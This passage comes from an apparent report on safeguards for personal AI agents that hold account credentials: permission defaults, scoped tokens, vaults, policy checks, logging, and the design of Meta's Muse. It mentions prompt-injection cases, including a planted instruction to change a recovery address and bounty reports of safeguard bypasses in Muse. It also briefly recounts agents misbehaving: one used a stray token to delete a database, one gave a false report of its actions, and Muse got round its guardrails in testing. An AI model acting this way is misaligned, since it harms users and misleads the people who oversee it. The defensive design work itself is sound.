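|---|---|---|
| Read in a connected account | Allowed, with login codes and reset links withheld | Nearly every errand starts with reading |
| Act within the task | Allowed, up to limits on spending and on messages to other people | The request implies the small steps |
| Log in with a stored credential | Allowed for accounts the task covers | The agent can't do the task from outside the account |
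| Fetch a login code | Approval each time | Services send codes to check that the holder is there |
| Change a password | Approval each time | It alters who can get in |
| Change a recovery contact or second factor | Left to the holder | The holder may not notice a mistake until they are locked out |
| Start recovery | Left to the holder | It tells the service that the holder has lost the credential |
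| Grant others access | Approval each time, naming the person or program | Whoever gets in can keep what they copy |

An account holder can loosen or tighten a default for a named account. They can't use the table to give an agent power over somebody else's account or to overrule a service that refuses agents.

Requiring an agent to ask before it uses a login code will annoy people most. Some sites have no passwords and send a code at every visit, so a user who sends an agent there might be surprised that it stops to ask. But an agent that fetches codes freely can enter any account that sends them to the same mailbox, whether or not the task involves that account. For a site that the agent visits every week, the user can approve codes from that sender in advance, which exposes only that account.

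Letting an agent change passwords with the account holder's approval is useful because people put off replacing leaked passwords, and somebody with forty of them will probably never type in forty new ones. A program other than the model should create each new password and save it where the holder will find it. Without such a program, the agent should hand the page over to the holder to make the change. Leaving all password changes to the holder would also be reasonable, and simpler, since nobody would have to ask where the new password went.

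A user's explicit consent would authorise an agent to change a recovery phone number just as it would a password. The default is stricter for recovery settings because a mistake in them can go unnoticed for a long time. People also change these settings so rarely that doing it by hand is little trouble.

The last row is arguably too lenient, since American statutes on powers of attorney single out delegation as an act that needs an express grant. But an approval that names who will receive access is an express grant, and sharing a calendar with a colleague is an ordinary task. "Others" has to include programs, because otherwise an agent could create an access token for a second agent, or a spare one for itself, without asking anybody.

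### An identity and a token for the agent

Suppose a woman hears that an online shop has leaked its customers' passwords and tells her agent to change hers. The shop accepts agents, and both it and the agent's developer have built every safeguard described here, though few real shops have done so.

The shop first needs to know who is making a request, so a customer's agent should use its own identity, linked to her account, instead of her session. Microsoft advises companies to give each agent a dedicated identity with a written purpose and a named human owner, and not to reuse an existing account or share one secret among several agents. If a company doesn't specify whether an agent acts as itself or as a user, the logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

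The agent's powers come from its tokens, not its identity. Its everyday token for the shop might let it only read and place orders. To set the new password, it needs a separate token that permits one operation on one account, works once and expires after ten minutes. The agent can request this token, but the shop should issue it only after the woman has approved the change. Microsoft recommends a similar pattern for companies, in which an agent keeps minimal permissions, gets more for a particular job and automatically loses the extra ones when the job ends. It warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice.

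Long-lived tokens are a risk mainly because of where people leave them. Okta's *Threat Research* lists source code, log files and text files on programmers' computers among these places, all of which thieves search. One token that Okta found through a plugin for an AI assistant gave access to data about every device in an organisation. Okta sells identity software, but its findings match what happened at PocketOS, where the coding agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file.

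Limiting a token's lifetime and limiting its scope protect against different accidents. Expiry makes a token that leaked last month useless, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds. A scope that excluded deletion would have saved the database even if the token had lasted for years.

Limits on agents are better developed for payments than for passwords. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), when its personal agent buys something through Link, Stripe's payment service, Link generates a single-use card number and the shop never receives the real one. A thief who steals that number after the purchase cannot use it. Consumer sites rarely offer a comparable one-time permission for changing a password.

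### A vault that supplies the secret

An online shop may require the current password before it accepts a new one. A credential vault can supply the current password without showing it to the model. Usually, the agent works with a placeholder string that is useless by itself, and a program the agent cannot access replaces it with the real credential as the request is sent.

Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes one way for developers to keep a token out of an agent's environment. The agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and sends a request without the token to the code-hosting site GitHub. A handler outside the sandbox attaches the token and forwards the request, so the token never enters the sandbox. The developer can replace the token at any time, and the next request will use the new one.

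The documentation for OpenClaw, the program Yue was using, describes placeholders that stand in for credentials and are tied to particular destinations. The software substitutes the real credential only for the site it belongs to and refuses placeholders it doesn't recognise. If a planted instruction gets the agent to send its credential to a stranger's site, the stranger receives only the useless placeholder. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it builds its own products this way because a credential that never enters the sandbox can't be extracted from it, whatever the cause of the attempt.

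For a password change the vault should also create the new password, or the model will know it. The order of the steps matters.

1. The vault generates the new password and saves it as pending, next to the old one.
2. It enters both in the shop's form.
3. The shop confirms the change.
4. The vault marks the new password as current, and deletes the old one after the next successful login.

If the vault saved the password only after the shop had confirmed it, a crash between the two steps would leave an account whose password nobody knew.

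Keeping a credential in a vault helps protect it from theft, but OpenClaw's developers concede that hiding it doesn't prevent "misuse of an authorized service". If the PocketOS agent had used its token through a vault, it could still have deleted the database in the same nine seconds without seeing the token. OpenClaw's developers also note that a permitted service can send a credential back to the agent, as a settings page does when it displays an access token.

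### A policy check outside the model

The vault should release a secret only after another program has approved the action. This policy check does the same job as the policy layer that AI Village recommends for support assistants.

In the woman's case, the check looks up which agent is asking, for whom, on which account and for what. Because the rule for passwords requires approval each time, the program displays a fixed sentence on her phone: "Replace the password for your shop account with a new one saved in your vault." She agrees, and the program allows that one operation. The shop issues the one-time token, and the vault fills in the form.

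Suppose instead that a web page had hidden an instruction for the agent to replace her recovery address as well. The check would refuse the change without asking her, because only the account holder may make it. Barring the agent from some acts even with ordinary approval has the practical advantage of sparing her misleading questions like this one.

Microsoft used a similar design for an agent that looks after cloud systems. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, explains that human review made the agent safer but limited what it could do alone, while standing credentials let it act freely but raised the risk. As a compromise, Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the software that runs it, so the agent can work unsupervised within limits it cannot widen.

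There is some disagreement about where to check whether an agent's request is allowed. One option is a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through. Michael Schwartz, who heads the identity company Gluu, thinks a gateway is not enough, because everything beyond it then treats the traffic as trusted. He wants a policy engine in each service, with its own record of decisions, according to Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*. Microsoft also tells developers to have every service recheck the agent's role and scope on each call.

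Schwartz's company would benefit from wider use of policy engines, but he is right that one gateway can be wrong or incomplete. The shop and the developer of the woman's agent can also check different things. The developer can know what she asked for, which the shop can't see. The shop knows which of its operations changes a password, and an agent can't avoid the shop's check by opening a different browser. If only one of them builds a check, the choice is between the shop's, which is harder to avoid, and the developer's, which is more likely to reflect what the woman wanted.

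### Notice and delay

After the password changes, the shop should notify the woman using the contact details it held before the change. This is usually automatic for a password change, but it is essential when a new recovery address is added, because a notice sent to the new address reaches only whoever put it there. At least one copy should go somewhere the agent can't read, such as an app on her phone.

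How much a delay helps depends on how often the holder looks. Suppose that a person checks a mailbox every T hours, and that the notice arrives at a random moment between two checks. The chance that they see it before a delay of d hours runs out is

d / T, or 1 if d is longer than T

If a person checks their mailbox every 12 hours and the delay is one hour, the chance that they see the notice before the delay ends is about 8%. If the notice goes to a phone they look at every half hour, the chance is 100%. Neither figure is a forecast, because people sleep and ignore notifications. But sending the notice somewhere the person looks more often can help more than making the delay much longer, and it doesn't inconvenience anybody.

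The woman's new password needs no delay, because she just approved it on a separate screen and thieves may already have the old one. A new recovery address should take effect only after a delay, even if it was entered by hand, because the service can't be sure the account holder entered it. If the service has no delay, the agent's developer can hold the operation in the policy check for an hour. This delays changes made through the agent, but not changes a thief makes directly through the service.

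### The record, and how to withdraw access

If the woman later can't log in on her tablet, a useful record lets her work out what the agent did and what permission it had to do it. Microsoft's list of what to log includes the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action, the user it acted for and a reference number that links entries in different systems. Stack Overflow's *ai agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) adds the prompt that led to the action. For her request, the record might look like this.

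| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acted | The agent, under its own identity |
| For whom | The account holder |
| What she asked | "Change my password at the shop" |
| Permission used | One-time token to set a password, valid for ten minutes |
| Approval | Yes, on her phone, with the exact sentence she saw |
| What changed | Password replaced, other sessions ended |
| Reference | One number shared by the agent's developer, the vault and the shop |

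The programs around the model should write this record, because a model's own report of its actions can be false, as Instinct's was. The record must also leave out the password. Okta found that API keys often end up in logs because programs put them in web addresses, which servers routinely record.

Logs are more useful when a service monitors them continuously. Stack Overflow points out that the attack through Meta's support assistant ran for roughly six weeks. Throughout that time, the same privileged action kept recurring for unrelated accounts, a pattern that a fairly simple alarm could catch.

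When the woman no longer wants the agent, she needs one control that cancels its tokens, ends its sessions and deletes the credentials its developer holds for her. Microsoft recommends that companies rehearse this, including reversing what the agent did. The same control should use the record to show her every change that will outlast the agent, such as a new recovery address. She can't always reverse a change by restoring the old value. For example, thieves have her old shop password, and many services refuse a password that the customer has used before.

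### How Muse is built

Muse has most of these parts. Each user gets a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. Sheasha describes the VM as two isolated domains on one machine. One domain, the runtime cell, contains the agent, the user's working files and the tools the agent runs. Text from strangers also arrives there. Meta keeps the sensitive services outside the cell, and a program with full administrative rights inside the cell does not have those rights over the machine as a whole. Meta designed the system on the assumption that an attacker may already be influencing the agent, which is sensible for software that reads email.

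A request leaves Muse in roughly this way.

1. The agent prepares the request with a surrogate in place of the real credential. The real passwords and tokens are in storage that the model can't read, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*.
2. Sentinel, the separate process that controls outgoing traffic, looks for an existing policy that permits the action. If it finds none, it asks the user, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains.
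3. If the action may proceed, Sentinel puts the real token into the request at the edge of the machine. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, describes this exchange.

Other models and classifiers, also outside the cell, inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch prompt injection. Users can see a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and can disconnect a service at any time.

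In the woman's case, Sentinel sees traffic on its way to the shop. If she has already permitted Muse to use the shop, an order and a password change are both requests to a permitted site, and Sentinel can treat them differently only if it can tell them apart. That should be easy for the connections Meta has built with particular services, where each operation has a name. It is harder in the browser, and harder still for the connectors that Muse can write for itself. Muse users would be best protected if Sentinel paused and asked them whenever it couldn't tell what a request would do.

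Employees who tested Muse up to launch week reported that it bypassed its guardrails and that its monitoring sometimes shut off. After the launch, the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported that malware already on a user's Mac could capture the token that controls the agent. Meta fixed the flaw within a day. The attack did not breach the cloud defences, because someone with the token can give Muse orders as its user, while Sentinel is designed to restrain the agent.

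Meta has since published more about what outsiders found. By November it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid reports, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. One report described a web page that imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool and got the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Another showed that specially formatted text could get past the filter that removes one-time codes from email, so Meta at least doesn't rely only on the model to ignore those codes.

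The largest reward, $300,000, was for a flaw in how the system decided which requests to trust. Muse's software accepted a marker that a local program added to requests. A change to the system then added the same marker to requests from outside. About four months before the launch, a researcher used this to reach conversations and access tokens on machines that Meta's staff were using for tests. eWEEK notes that Meta hasn't disclosed what those tokens permitted or whether it revoked them. Meta corrected all of these flaws, but the last one illustrates a risk of credential stores. They are usually safer than scattered text files, but a failure is much worse because they keep many secrets in one place.

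New features can also create ways into an account that the original design didn't have to cover. On 17 September Meta released a Mac version of Muse that can read the user's Messages app if the user permits it. Many people's Macs receive the same text messages as their phones, including login codes, and an email filter doesn't block those.

These limits all apply to Muse, but users still have to trust Meta itself. Meta's policies forbid it to look inside a user's VM, but David Singleton, a Meta vice president, told Wired that the company technically could. Meta plans to offer a Confidential VM later in 2026, encrypted with a key that only the user holds.

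### Agents at work

Microsoft's guidance for companies is looser than the table in that it names no role that an agent may never hold and no action that a person must always carry out. It does put deletions, exports and changes of privilege behind an extra approval. A new password or recovery contact would most naturally count as a change of privilege. The guidance also describes broad Owner or Admin roles as the fastest way to create long-term risk, because teams grant them to get a trial working and never take them back.

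The difference is partly justified. A company has administrators who can restore an employee's access the same afternoon, while a private person who loses a recovery address may have nobody to call. This justification is weaker for the administrators' accounts. An agent that can reset any employee's password has the powers Meta gave its support assistant, and a company would be wise to reserve those powers for people.

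Microsoft describes how small permissions add up. A team gives an agent a read-only role, then wants it to fix what it finds, and grants more access than the job needs because redesigning the role is tedious. Access to email, files, support tickets and source code may each look harmless, but together they let the agent do things that nobody approved as a whole. Microsoft therefore wants companies to examine an agent's combined permissions, much as a person might work out which accounts could be opened through their mailbox.

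These limits don't help with an agent that the company doesn't know about. People downloaded Muse more than 2.5 million times in its first 13 days, and an employee can connect it to work accounts without asking. Columbus found no central view in Muse for a company's security team. The company can see the grant if the employee connects a service through OAuth, but pasting in an API key creates no grant, so the company has to find the agent in the service's own records.

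### Sites that offer only a login

Most of this design assumes that a service offers tokens with a useful scope, but many consumer sites don't. Cloudflare calls ordinary API tokens the simplest and least secure way to connect an agent, and most shops don't offer their customers even those. At these shops, an agent can only use an account through a browser session.

A session can also undo a limit placed elsewhere. Write T for the acts that a route technically permits and P for the acts that the policy check lets through on that route. An agent with two routes into an account can do

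(T₁ ∩ P₁) ∪ (T₂ ∩ P₂)

where ∩ means that both must permit the act and ∪ means that either route is enough. Say the first route is a token that only reads orders, and the second is a browser session that can read, buy and change the password. If nothing checks the browser, P₂ contains everything and the agent can do all three. Narrowing the token further achieves nothing until somebody closes or checks the second route.

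The crudest limit on a browser is a list of sites it may visit. Cloudflare's software lets a developer set such a list and change it while the agent is working, so the agent can fetch what it needs from the internet and then continue offline. The list keeps the agent away from the woman's bank while it shops, but it can't block the shop's settings page without also blocking its order page.

Cloudflare's system can also decrypt traffic in transit and inspect the full address of each request, so a developer could block the password-change page on a site that is otherwise allowed. To find that page, a policy check could follow the standard address that some websites provide for browsers that change passwords. On other sites the check would have to guess, and it would fail on a site that handles everything at one address.

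If no check can distinguish ordinary use of an account from changes to its credentials, the user can log the agent in only for the task and log it out afterwards. They can also prefer services that ask for the password or a passkey again before a change, though this only helps if the password vault doesn't supply it without approval. Some accounts will still have no good way to give an agent limited access, and people should keep agents out of those accounts if losing them would do serious harm.

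### What delegation standards cover

Standards could save each shop and developer from having to invent its own version of these limits. OAuth does this only partly, because each company defines its own scopes. Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic developed, gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data. According to Biometric Update, the security of those connections is an open question.

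*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South and colleagues, proposes extending OAuth with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records what the user permits the agent to do. For the woman's request, the shop could use these tokens to confirm that the agent is hers and that she allowed it to set a password. The paper also suggests turning plain-language instructions into rules that software can enforce and people can inspect. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in 2025. The paper favours agents that openly act on a user's behalf over agents that impersonate the user.

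Both works are about passing a user's permission to a service in a form the service can verify. Neither settles when an agent may change a password or recover an account. A delegation token can record permission to change a password only if the service treats that as a separate operation. A service with a single "manage account" scope would leave its users to work out for themselves how to limit the agent.

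NIST and the FIDO Alliance have also turned their attention to AI agents in 2026. NIST's current recovery rules and the FIDO Alliance's 2019 advice were written for people who have lost their own credentials, and neither gives specific guidance to a service that receives a recovery request from someone's agent. A standard that dealt with credentials would need a common name for each act in the lower half of the table. It would also need a rule that a broader permission never includes any of these acts, much as a person acting under a power of attorney can make gifts only if the document specifically allows it.

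### The cost in usefulness

Every limit makes an agent slower or less capable, and people use agents because they don't want to deal with their accounts. But some limits interrupt the user much more often than others. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps in a week, four of which fetch a login code, and changes a password once every two months. The defaults would interrupt its user about four times a week, nearly always for a code, and for less than 1% of what the agent does. The user would hardly notice the rules on passwords, recovery and second factors. An agent that works mainly on sites that log people in by code would interrupt its user far more, so it makes sense for that user to give standing approval for codes from those sites.

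Actions that only the account holder can take will be hardest for people who rely on an agent because they can't easily use a screen. The design could let their recovery contact, a role NIST defines, also confirm a new recovery number. This is slower than letting the agent do it, and it assumes they have somebody they trust.

Limits that are too tight are also dangerous, because people look for ways around them. The employee whose assistant couldn't access Confluence looked for another token that would let it in, and other people will do the same. A user whose agent keeps stopping at the vault can paste the password into the chat, where the model can read it and the vault can no longer protect it.
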